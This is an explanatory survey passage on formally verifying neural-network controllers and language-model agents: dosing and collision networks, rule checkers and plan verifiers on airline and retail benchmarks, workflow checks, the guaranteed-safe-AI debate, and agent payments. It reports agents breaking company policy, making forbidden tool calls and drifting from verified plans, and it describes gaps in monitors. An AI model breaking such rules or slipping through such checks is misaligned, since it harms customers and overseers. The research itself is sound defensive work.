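Jeannin and colleagues' theorem about safe advice may offer a way to cover the closed loop, because it holds regardless of which program gives the advice. If a verifier can prove that a network's advice is always safe by their definition, the theorem applies to the network too.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. The method starts with a set of permitted actions already proved safe in a logic for moving systems. It derives a specification for the network from that set, then uses network verifiers to check the network against it. The result covers unlimited time, by the same kind of induction as in the proof about safe advice. Other closed-loop tools calculate, one step at a time, all the positions the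 system could reach, and their errors build up until the result is useless.

The difficulty is that the safe regions are not always simple. In the earlier example, a climb at 25 feet per second was safe only if the other aircraft was less than

25(*r* − 500)/*c* − 139

feet above, where *r* is the horizontal distance and *c* the closing speed. If *c* is fixed, this limit is a straight line, which network verifiers can handle. If *c* can vary too, the formula divides one unknown by another, which most of them cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a second method, Mosaic, which breaks such a problem into simpler ones with straight-line limits.

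They tried the combination on networks that give climb and descent advice. For some scenarios, they proved that the aircraft would never have a near-collision, however long the encounter lasted. For others, they found that the network was unsafe and listed every region of inputs where it failed. An engineer could use the list to retrain the network or to block its advice in those regions. But the proofs still rely on assumptions about how the aircraft move and how accurate the sensors are.

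### A network that chooses drug doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used a similar approach outside aviation. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Their small network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the current blood concentration of the drug and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

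The safety argument needs only a simple property of the network. Let *c* be the current concentration, *L* the safe limit, and *p* the most that one gram of the drug can add to the concentration. For every permitted input, the dose *d* must satisfy

*c* + *pd* ≤ *L*

With made-up values of *L* = 20, *p* = 10 and *c* = 12, the network may give up to 0.8 grams. If the concentration has fallen to 9 by the next dose, the network may give up to 1.1 grams.

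A network verifier called Marabou checks this property. Sirman and colleagues then used Rocq, which checks mathematical proofs, to show that if the property holds, the concentration stays below the limit for any number of doses. The proof requires the doses to be far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. The contribution of earlier doses is therefore already falling when a new dose is given, and the inequality guarantees that the new dose cannot take the total above *L*.

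Sirman and colleagues are open about the limits of this result:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an assumption, without a proof it can check, so a bug in Marabou could make the whole result false.
- The model treats the body as a single container and assumes the patient takes the drug by mouth. More accurate models exist.
- The training data came from 50 simulated patients.
- They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections.

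The last point matters because the specification concerns only overdoses. A network that always gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy it, even though the patient could die of the infection.

Another limit is that the theorem as stated bounds a total that includes only the doses the network gives. Drug already in the patient's blood affects the network's first choice but is not part of the total. The same kind of argument could probably cover it with an extra term, since that drug is also leaving the body, but Rocq cannot detect that the total omits something a reader would expect it to include.

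Rocq also cannot check whether the measured concentration is right. If the laboratory's computer reports 12 when the true value is 16, a dose of 0.8 grams satisfies the property but may raise the concentration to 24. The inequality can allow for a known maximum error. If the reported value may be up to 4 too low, the network must satisfy *c* + 4 + *pd* ≤ *L*, which would limit this dose to 0.4 grams.

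Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities ("less than" rather than "at most"), and translating the original specification directly would have made the check unsound. Sirman and colleagues instead proved a slightly stricter version, which requires the network to choose a dose so small that they count it as zero whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit.

### Tasks with no formal specification

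A dose limit and a safe distance between aircraft are both numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian. Using pictures of dogs and cats as an example, Bollig says it would be extremely hard to define mathematically which images show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

Researchers therefore verify related properties that they can write down. One is robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the answer. Another is a form of fairness, such as a lending network giving the same answer for two applicants who differ only in gender.

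Neither implies that the answer is right. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. To rule out such networks, researchers can start from photographs that people have labelled and prove that a network's answer stays correct when each photograph is changed slightly. In Ladner and colleagues' results, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% of them a verifier proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs cover only images very close to the test images, not a photograph of a different street.

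Small independent changes to pixels are also a poor model of fog or darkness. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a range of pixel values wide enough to include a night-time version of an image includes countless images that no camera could produce. A verifier would probably find a counterexample among them, but it would have little relevance to driving.

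In one study, researchers examined small networks that steer a simulated car. At each point along the route, they rendered a clear image and another from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then used a verifier to check the network on every blend of the two, from 0% to 100%. Each position therefore has one unknown, the strength of the blend, instead of thousands of pixel values. On one road they covered 133 positions in minutes, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ runs.

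Steering has a measurable goal because the car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. Researchers used this margin to calculate how large a steering error the car could tolerate, though the calculation includes one value fitted to earlier simulated drives. They found a network that seemed acceptable in the conditions they had rendered but did worse when a condition's strength fell between the rendered levels. They describe their evidence for such failures between test cases as preliminary.

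The method depends on how realistic the blends are. An even blend of day and night shows the headlights at half strength, which is not how a road looks at dusk. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. The images were convincing, but the networks reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, so the team abandoned the formula. They also left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random. The hard part was finding a range of images that matched real conditions, since the verifier could handle any range it was given.

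### What survives retraining

A proof about a network applies only to one set of weights. If retraining changes the small network above to *y* = 1.1 × ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*), its largest output rises to 1.1 and the old proof no longer applies. Even a small change in the weights can break a property, because the old network may have satisfied it by a very small margin.

The proof about motion can remain valid after a network is retrained, because the theorems behind VerSAILLE and Vancomycert apply to any network that meets the specification. An engineer needs to repeat only the check that the network meets it. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, that check now takes minutes or hours, so a company could run it before every release.

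Another option is to prove that the old and new networks always choose the same action over some range of inputs, which Bollig includes among the properties that one can state formally. Properties of the old network's choices in that range would then also hold for the new network's choices. But people usually retrain a network to change what it does, so they would first have to decide where its behaviour should stay the same.

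Even without retraining, a network can also receive inputs that its proof does not cover. Vancomycert's proof covers patients aged 18 to 89, so it does not apply to a patient of 92. A runtime check can easily catch this by comparing each input with the stated range. It is much harder to check whether a new camera image falls within the range that a proof covers.

### An argument that complete verification is impossible

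Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit on verification that no faster computer could overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record could print it.

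Hasan represents a decision as a string *x* that contains the input, the output and the policy, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the decision complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound proof system, once *n* is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*".

Suppose the system could prove a statement of the form *K*(*x*) > *n* for some very large *n*. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for this *n*, and print the *x* it mentions. The program needs only fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes few digits to write, so it is much shorter than *n*. But then *x* has a description shorter than *n*, which contradicts *K*(*x*) > *n*.

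The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. It rules out proving both that a decision complies and that it is complex. All the difficulty lies in proving that the decision is complex, which a verifier does not have to do.

The small network is a counterexample to Hasan's conclusion. If we choose the digits of *a* and *b* by tossing a coin a million times for each, the resulting decision has very high complexity, and no fixed proof system could prove that complexity for arbitrarily long strings of digits chosen this way. But the two-line argument still proves that *y* is at most 1, because it applies to every *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. More generally, if a program can check whether a single decision complies, running that program is enough to prove compliance, however complex the decision is.

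The argument is therefore no reason for an engineer to expect less from the verifiers described here. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, which would be impossible for complex decisions if the theorem ruled out such proofs.

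## Language-model agents whose actions pass through a rule checker

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An airline can connect one to its booking system and let it change and cancel reservations in response to messages from customers or their software. The airline gives the model written rules, but nobody can yet prove that the model will follow them.

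The methods that verified a drug-dosing network do not work on language models. VGGNet16 had 138 million parameters, and the proofs about it covered only slight changes to particular images. GPT-OSS-20B, which counts as a small language model, has roughly 150 times as many parameters. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, using the tokens it has already written, so a verifier would have to handle a calculation of no fixed length. The input can be any text, whereas the aircraft networks took five numbers within known ranges. Even a fast enough verifier would need a mathematical definition of a reply that follows the airline's rules.

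An action is much easier to specify. To cancel a reservation, the agent sends the booking system a short structured message with the reservation number, and an ordinary program can compare that message with the booking and the rules. Researchers have therefore mostly checked the workflow around the model before deployment, or each action before it takes effect, rather than trying to prove the model itself correct.

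*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that records which documents, messages and tool results could have influenced each of an agent's actions. The paper assumes that the model may attempt anything. With FORGE, a company can forbid any outgoing email that depends on both a confidential file and a document from an untrusted source, while allowing emails that depend on only one of them. A program that saw only the email could not apply this rule, because it would not know which sources had influenced the email. FORGE blocks the forbidden email regardless of why the model wrote it, provided that the rule matches what the company wants and the record of influences is complete.

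### Safe success and the verifier tax

Blocking a forbidden action does not finish the customer's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both compliance and completion on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A second language model plays the customer, and the test compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one.

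Their main measure is the safe success rate. For run *i*, let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 if not, and let *Vᵢ* be 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 if not. Over *n* runs,

safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *Rᵢ*(1 − *Vᵢ*)

An agent that makes the right refund without confirming the customer's identity completes the task (*R* = 1) but breaks a rule (*V* = 1), so the run adds nothing to the score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) had earlier used a similar measure for agents that operate websites. Scores on that measure fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same.

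Sah and colleagues compared three designs:

- The model acts directly, with no checker.
- The model plans a step, proposes an action and then checks the proposal against general criteria, such as whether the customer's identity is confirmed.
- The model does the same, but its instructions for checking also include the company's rules.

Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. An audit script then searched the logs for violations: changes made before the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, irreversible transactions made without the customer's agreement, and data that did not come from the records. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, then the safe success rate.

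| Model and tasks | No checker | Checker without the company's rules | Checker with the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. The designs with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the simplest design, which has neither a checker nor a planning step. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, though some of the extra tokens go to planning.

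In one run the checker worked as intended. The simulated customer wanted a full refund on a ticket and claimed to have bought it ten hours earlier. The agent looked up the booking, which was more than 24 hours old and not refundable, but planned the refund anyway. The checker rejected it, and the agent explained the rule and passed the customer to a person. The check succeeded despite the customer's false claim because the airline had its own record of the booking time.

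### How much the checker was to blame

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, summarises this result as "Enforcement reduces SSR", meaning the safe success rate. The table does not support that, because safe success was at least as high with a checker as without one in all eight comparisons. These two models almost never completed a task within the rules even without a checker, so there was very little safe success to reduce.

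The 94% figure also needs care, because the checker and the audit were probably applying different standards. The figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where about 97% of successful runs still contained a violation even when the checker had the rules. If each non-compliant proposal independently had a 94.1% chance of being intercepted, a run would need about 58 such proposals to have a 97% chance of letting one through. But a run had at most 15 turns with three attempts each, or 45 proposals in total. Sah and colleagues say that a checker that reads only text has trouble establishing where a piece of data came from, and data provenance was the problem the audit found most often with this model.

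The same language model acted and checked the actions. If it misapplies a rule in one role, it may well misapply it in the other, much as NATS's backup converter failed on the same flight plan as the primary.

After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal by default, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker. Counting all 28 as failures would remove only one success. On the retail tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 added two percentage points to the completion rate, and raising it to 80 added nothing more.

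Rejections alone seem to have lowered the success rate only slightly. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, runs with only a rejection 18.7%, and runs with both 7.7%. These comparisons are not controlled, since harder tasks probably produce more rejections and more tool errors, but they suggest that the models' difficulty with the tools lowered success more than the checker did.

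### Stronger models and checks written as code

Stronger models do far better without any special checker, so a safe success rate below 5% is not typical of agents in general. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, with 165 tasks that include something the agent must not do. Averaged over 16 model runs, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts at these tasks and met every requirement, prohibitions included, in 66.8%. On 390 tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded 82.1% of the time.

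Language-model agents still break rules too often for a business to rely on the written policy alone. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its instructions but still carried out forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke them. Other language models used as checkers had error rates of 10% to 17%, while a checker trained for the job had an error rate of about 8%.

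Some rules don't need a language model to check them. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short programs, called gates, for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of the same test. A gate reads the proposed action and the current database, then allows the action or rejects it with a reason. One gate allows a cancellation only if the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already flown make the reservation eligible.

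The gates matter because the simulated airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. In 78% of its failures, gpt-4o-mini, a cheap older model, left the database wrong without an error message. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The success rate of gpt-5.2, a stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

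The gates make no model calls, so they avoid most of the verifier tax, but they help only where the tools allow forbidden actions. In the retail tasks, the tools already refuse forbidden cancellations, and gates added little. Of the four gates, the cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another gate was right in only 5% of its rejections, and because it is written as code, it will repeat the same errors when given the same inputs.

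### Verifying the plan as well as the action

A rule checker can block an action but can't provide the agent's next step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the agent write a plan and verifying the plan before any tool runs.

They first turn the company's policy into formulas about sequences of tool calls. One airline rule says that the agent must check whether any flight has been flown before it cancels a trip. Let *c* be any cancellation call, *c*′ a call that checks for flown flights, and ≺ mean "happens before". The rule becomes:

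for every *c* there is a *c*′ such that *c*′ ≺ *c*, both concern the same reservation, and *c*′ returned "none flown"

The agent writes its plan in a small programming language with explicit steps and branches. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that, on every path through the plan, each tool call receives acceptable inputs, the plan never reaches a step with no way forward, and every formula holds. In one example, a plan checks that the customer booked within 24 hours but doesn't check whether any flights have already been flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

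The model may depart from a verified plan, so a monitor tests each call against the same formulas as it happens. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can check the plan for a permitted next step.

He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the checker raised safe success on airline tasks from 52.0% to 88.0%, at 2.5 times the cost per task. On retail tasks, safe success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%, at 1.7 times the cost. On long file and document tasks, it rose only from 11.6% to 18.6%, although the model completed 30.2% of those tasks without a checker when runs that broke rules are counted. The system also can't supply ability that a model lacks, and GPT-5.4-mini reached only 35.1% on the retail tasks.

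No run with the full system violated a formula, but this is true almost by definition because the monitor blocks any action that would count as a violation. The success rates are more informative because the tests check the final result separately.

On the airline tasks, He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time, and most of the gain came from the monitor:

| Configuration | Safe success, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success, Gemini 3 Flash |
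|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 50% | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 62% |

Dantas and colleagues report a similar result from Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one while the model is still writing the call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Together with the results from the gates, this suggests that the verifier tax is not a general law, since a capable model with precise checks can become both safer and more useful.

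### Actions that no longer fit

An action can comply with every rule and still do the wrong thing because its environment has changed. Althoubi (2026) studied this problem in *Look Before You Leap* for agents that edit program files. An edit can identify the text to replace by its position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", or by quoting it.

If someone inserts a line near the top of the file before the edit arrives, the edit's line numbers point to the wrong place. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made edits by line number silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text never did so. They either found the text or failed with an error, after which the agent could reread the file. As in the repair to the Amazon model, where an Enactor compares plan numbers at the moment of writing, the message carries evidence of the state its sender assumed. But exact matching also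 refuses many harmless edits. Only 17.6% went through under the test's disturbances, which included changed indentation.

Althoubi also tested a checker for commands that an agent enters on the command line. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Its tests for correct syntax and for whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from comparing a command's options with the program's help text, which was sometimes incomplete. Neither checker tests whether the agent should make the change.

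### When the formal rule is not the rule

All these checks rely on someone turning written rules into code or formulas, and language models increasingly write the first draft. Dantas and colleagues regard this step as the main bottleneck. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language that states a problem's starting facts and goal. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%.

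These figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would get an airline's policy wrong, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and planning problems are not safety rules. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still showed a gap between valid and correct output when Bisharat and colleagues tested it on TLA+.

A wrong translation can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking *and* before the customer has taken any of the flights, and the translation leaves out the second condition. A customer books in the evening, flies the first leg the next morning and asks at noon to cancel the whole trip for a refund. Dafny proves that the plan complies with the translated rule, the monitor allows the call, and the report shows 100% compliance, even though the airline's actual rule forbids the cancellation.

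Verification shows that the formal rules permit a run. If those rules also permit runs that the company does not intend to permit, a verified run may be one of them. When the rules are too strict, customers complain about wrongful refusals and somebody investigates, but nothing draws attention to rules that are too permissive, because the same formulas determine what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation.

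The airline policy needed 24 formulas. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). He and colleagues spent a few hours checking each policy clause by clause, and still had to correct some formulas and add others when they audited their results. If a rule is missing from the formulas, an agent can break it without affecting its compliance score. According to *NOMOS* (2026), FORGE looks for such gaps by comparing its formal rules with the clauses of the written policy, alongside a manual review.

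One remedy is to test the rules themselves on cases with known answers, including difficult ones such as a trip that has been only partly flown. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that ask the user about ambiguous wording or break a complicated requirement into simpler parts. These methods reduce errors in meaning but don't eliminate them.

The survey grades nine principal claims by how likely further studies are to change them. Seven, including the translation figures and the verifier tax, get the lowest grade, and most of the nine rest on one or two studies. The survey's repeat search in September 2026 found ten suitable earlier studies that the first search had missed.

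### Checking a workflow before deployment

Many companies restrict an agent to a workflow, a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and each arrow shows which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from workflows built with four popular toolkits and checks it without running the agent.

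The tool can find some faults just by searching the graph. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A test with urgent emails would pass because those still get replies, but replies to ordinary emails are drafted and never sent. The tool finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

It can also check whether an agent could reach a sensitive tool without human approval. It deletes every approval step from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path avoids approval. The search covers every branch the model might choose, so nobody has to predict the choice. It may also report paths that can never occur in practice, because it assumes that every branch is possible.

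Of 18 workflows, five had structural faults and ten lacked a human approval step. Xavier and colleagues built the workflows themselves and included typical mistakes on purpose, so these counts don't estimate how common such faults are. Some of the ten workflows without an approval step were low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. Better evidence of the method's value is that it found a missing review step in a workflow where ten random runs had all avoided the faulty path. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

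Agents working at the same time face the kind of timing problems that brought down DynamoDB's addresses. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs how the agents coordinate, including which agents may send which messages and lock which files. It then writes each agent's steps in a form that the TLA+ model checker can explore. Where an agent must make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for changes, these steps cover both outcomes. If the checker finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and repairs the design.

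In a typical fault, a coordinator expects three messages and stops after the third. If another agent has a tool failure and resends its work, the fourth message is never read, and the sender waits forever for a reply.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced designs for 48 tasks. Thirty passed on the first try, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. Of the 16 hardest tasks, only four had designs that passed on the first try. The largest model checked had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute.

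Xia and colleagues then had agents based on a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, carry out the tasks under four arrangements, with 432 runs of each:

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Verified design, with a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| The same instructions without that monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A central program that manages all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
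| Agents that coordinate only by chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The central program prevented the most deadlocks but completed far fewer tasks than the monitored design, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues compared designs before and after repair on 15 tasks, using the same monitor. The share of runs that got stuck fell from 31.1% to 14.1%.

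The deadlock rate did not fall to zero, although the model checker had found no deadlock in the repaired designs. The agents receive the verified steps as written instructions and sometimes take them out of order, and the monitor checks only whether a message or lock is allowed, not whether it comes in the right order. A language model can depart from a correct design at any step, whereas AWS's code had drifted from one over years. The model checker also allowed only a few waiting messages per channel, and some repairs simplified how agents retry to make the model of the design small enough to check. The check does not cover the quality of the agents' work.

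### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach from bookings and files to AI systems that act on the physical world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an independently checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on probability, for example that the chance of a forbidden outcome is below one in a million. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the idea.

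The airline system of He and colleagues has the same three parts on a small scale: a world model that describes what each booking tool accepts and returns, a specification consisting of the policy formulas, and a verifier, Dafny.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious dangers any time soon. A proof is about symbols, so it covers the physical world only as well as the underlying model does. The most feared dangers, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, a proof would require precise measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles before it becomes dangerous itself. Checking a proof about a physical machine is also not enough, because the checker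 would have to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it, to know that it matches the proof.

Let *ε* be the proved limit on the chance of harm when the world model is accurate enough, and let *δ* be the chance that it isn't. The total chance of harm is then at most *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a hundred, the limit on the total is about 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it. The main objection, Dickson's, is in effect that *δ* is large, or unknown, in the cases that matter.

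Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that it offers guarantees only relative to a world model. It does not require a model of everything, since a narrower one can be enough for a particular use, or proofs about the inside of a neural network. A model can also allow for ignorance by using ranges instead of exact values, as a collision-avoidance proof does when it shrinks the safe region to cover sensor error. Supporters also suggest monitoring for departures from the model during operation and switching to a simpler backup controller when one occurs.

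These replies are convincing for well-understood machines, where engineers already work this way, but less convincing for Dickson's hardest cases. A range wide enough to cover everything unknown about a new virus would probably rule out nearly every useful action, and a monitor can detect only departures that show up in its measurements before the harm is done.

Since then, AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for the verifier's part of the work, as the 102-day proof of the xv6 operating system shows. There has been no comparable advance in the world model or the specification. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task, and the verified systems they surveyed handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions.

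Customer service has been a good place to start because almost everything that the rules mention is in a database. Soteria stops the run if a tool returns something that the tool's description rules out, which is a simple form of the backup that supporters have in mind. But if the airline's database wrongly lists a flown flight as unflown, the tool's answer still fits the description, and the agent cancels the trip with a valid proof.

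## Language-model agents that trade with and pay each other

The airline agents in those tests worked for the company whose database they consulted. A shopping agent, however, has to rely on information from sellers, who profit if its user buys. Sellers increasingly use agents too, so one language model describes the goods, another decides whether to accept the description, and a payment is made without a person approving it.

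### What runs today

Machines already make many payments to each other, though mostly for things that cost a few cents. x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent requests some data, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the server delivers the data. Tech Times reports that by late April 2026, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million such payments, totaling roughly $50 million, or about 30 cents each.

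Shopping has moved more slowly. In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. Only about 12 of the millions of merchants on the sales platform Shopify had started using it. For larger purchases, Google has launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 relies on cryptographically signed "mandates", according to *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025).

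According to a legal alert on Mondaq, Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match the instruction, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard gives registered agents cryptographic credentials so that merchants can distinguish them from malicious bots.

Banks are at an earlier stage. CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans* describes a trial that CNBC reported in November 2026. An agent for Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, requested a currency exchange to keep enough euros in its JP Morgan account. The exchange was simulated. JP Morgan's Wee Kee Toh said that if a company authorises an agent to transact up to $5 million, the system will automatically reject larger requests. If the limit applies to each request separately, an agent could still exceed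 $5 million in total by making two requests for $4 million each.

| System | What agents do with it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Pay small amounts for data and services | Live |
| AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Payments | Pay by x402 from AWS's platform | Live since May 2026 |
| AP2 | Pay under a signed mandate | Launched in 2025 |
| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Pay by card through registered providers or agents | Requirements issued, Visa's programme expanded in April 2026 |
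| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Buy from shops inside a chat | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| JP Morgan and Hyundai Card, first phase | Request a currency exchange | Simulated |
| JP Morgan and Hyundai Card, second phase | Negotiate with and pay one another | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

### A trip for under $1,000

Suppose a user in Denver wants a week in Lisbon for under $1,000. The exact messages differ between protocols, but a purchase under a signed mandate might go like this:

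1. The user tells her agent what she wants. The agent drafts a mandate for one return trip from Denver to Lisbon, 3 to 10 May, at no more than $1,000 in total. The mandate has a number and expires at midnight. She signs it on her phone.
2. The agent asks three travel companies' agents for offers.
3. One of them replies with a trip for $940, describes the ticket as refundable, and signs the offer.
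4. The user's agent chooses this offer and sends its acceptance with the mandate.
5. The travel company's program checks the signature, dates, price and expiry time, then requests $940 from the payment provider.
6. The payment provider checks the mandate too, confirms that nobody has used its number before, and pays.

The phone calculates the signature from a private key and the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character has changed, so neither agent can change $1,000 to $10,000 undetected. The signature proves that somebody with access to the key approved this text, but that person may have been a thief with the user's phone. The text may also differ from what the user meant, for example if she asked for "early May" and the agent wrote its own interpretation, 3 to 10 May.

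The spending limit is as easy to prove as a trading firm's exposure limit. If the payment provider pays only once per mandate and never more than the stated amount, this mandate can cost the user at most $1,000, however badly both agents behave. Without the record of used numbers, the agent could accept all three companies' offers under the same mandate. Each company would find its own price within the limit, and the user could pay almost $3,000.

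None of these checks shows that the offer is true, suitable or fairly priced. The company's signature on the word "refundable" proves who made the claim, which may help the user in a later dispute, but the ticket may still not be refundable. Her agent could ask the airline for the fare rules if it accepts the airline as an authority on them.

Suitability is harder to check, because the user may never have stated the relevant condition. Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of a user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could add a minimum connection time to her next mandate, but she can't list everything that might make a trip useless. The price could also be poor, since the $940 payment would pass every check even if another company offered the same trip for $850.

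### Whether the law treats the payment as authorised

If the user misses her connection and disputes the $940, her position under US law depends partly on how she paid. Mondaq describes three sets of rules:

- Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's account. If she gave the agent her credentials, the law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what she intended.
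- Regulation Z covers consumer credit cards. The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or *apparent* authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. She can still dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.
- Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised.

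Under Article 4A, whether a payment order passed the agreed check can matter more than whether anyone wanted the payment. If a company's agent sends a mistaken order with the right credentials, the company would probably have to bear the loss or recover it from someone other than the bank.

These rules mostly settle disputes with banks. According to Mondaq, disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent carry more risk, and the statutes do not resolve them. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A signed mandate would be good evidence of the $1,000 limit but would not settle whether a usable connection was an implied condition.

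Tech Times argues instead that Regulation E assumes a human initiated the transaction and does not address an agent that violates its instructions. The wording leaves some room for this view, because the relevant exception concerns a "person" to whom the consumer gave the means of access, and a program is not obviously a person. A bank could reply that the person is the company running the agent. Tech Times also says that consumers who pay with stablecoins, including over x402, have no card issuer to dispute the charge with and no Regulation E claim.

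### The booking system that let an agent remove another customer

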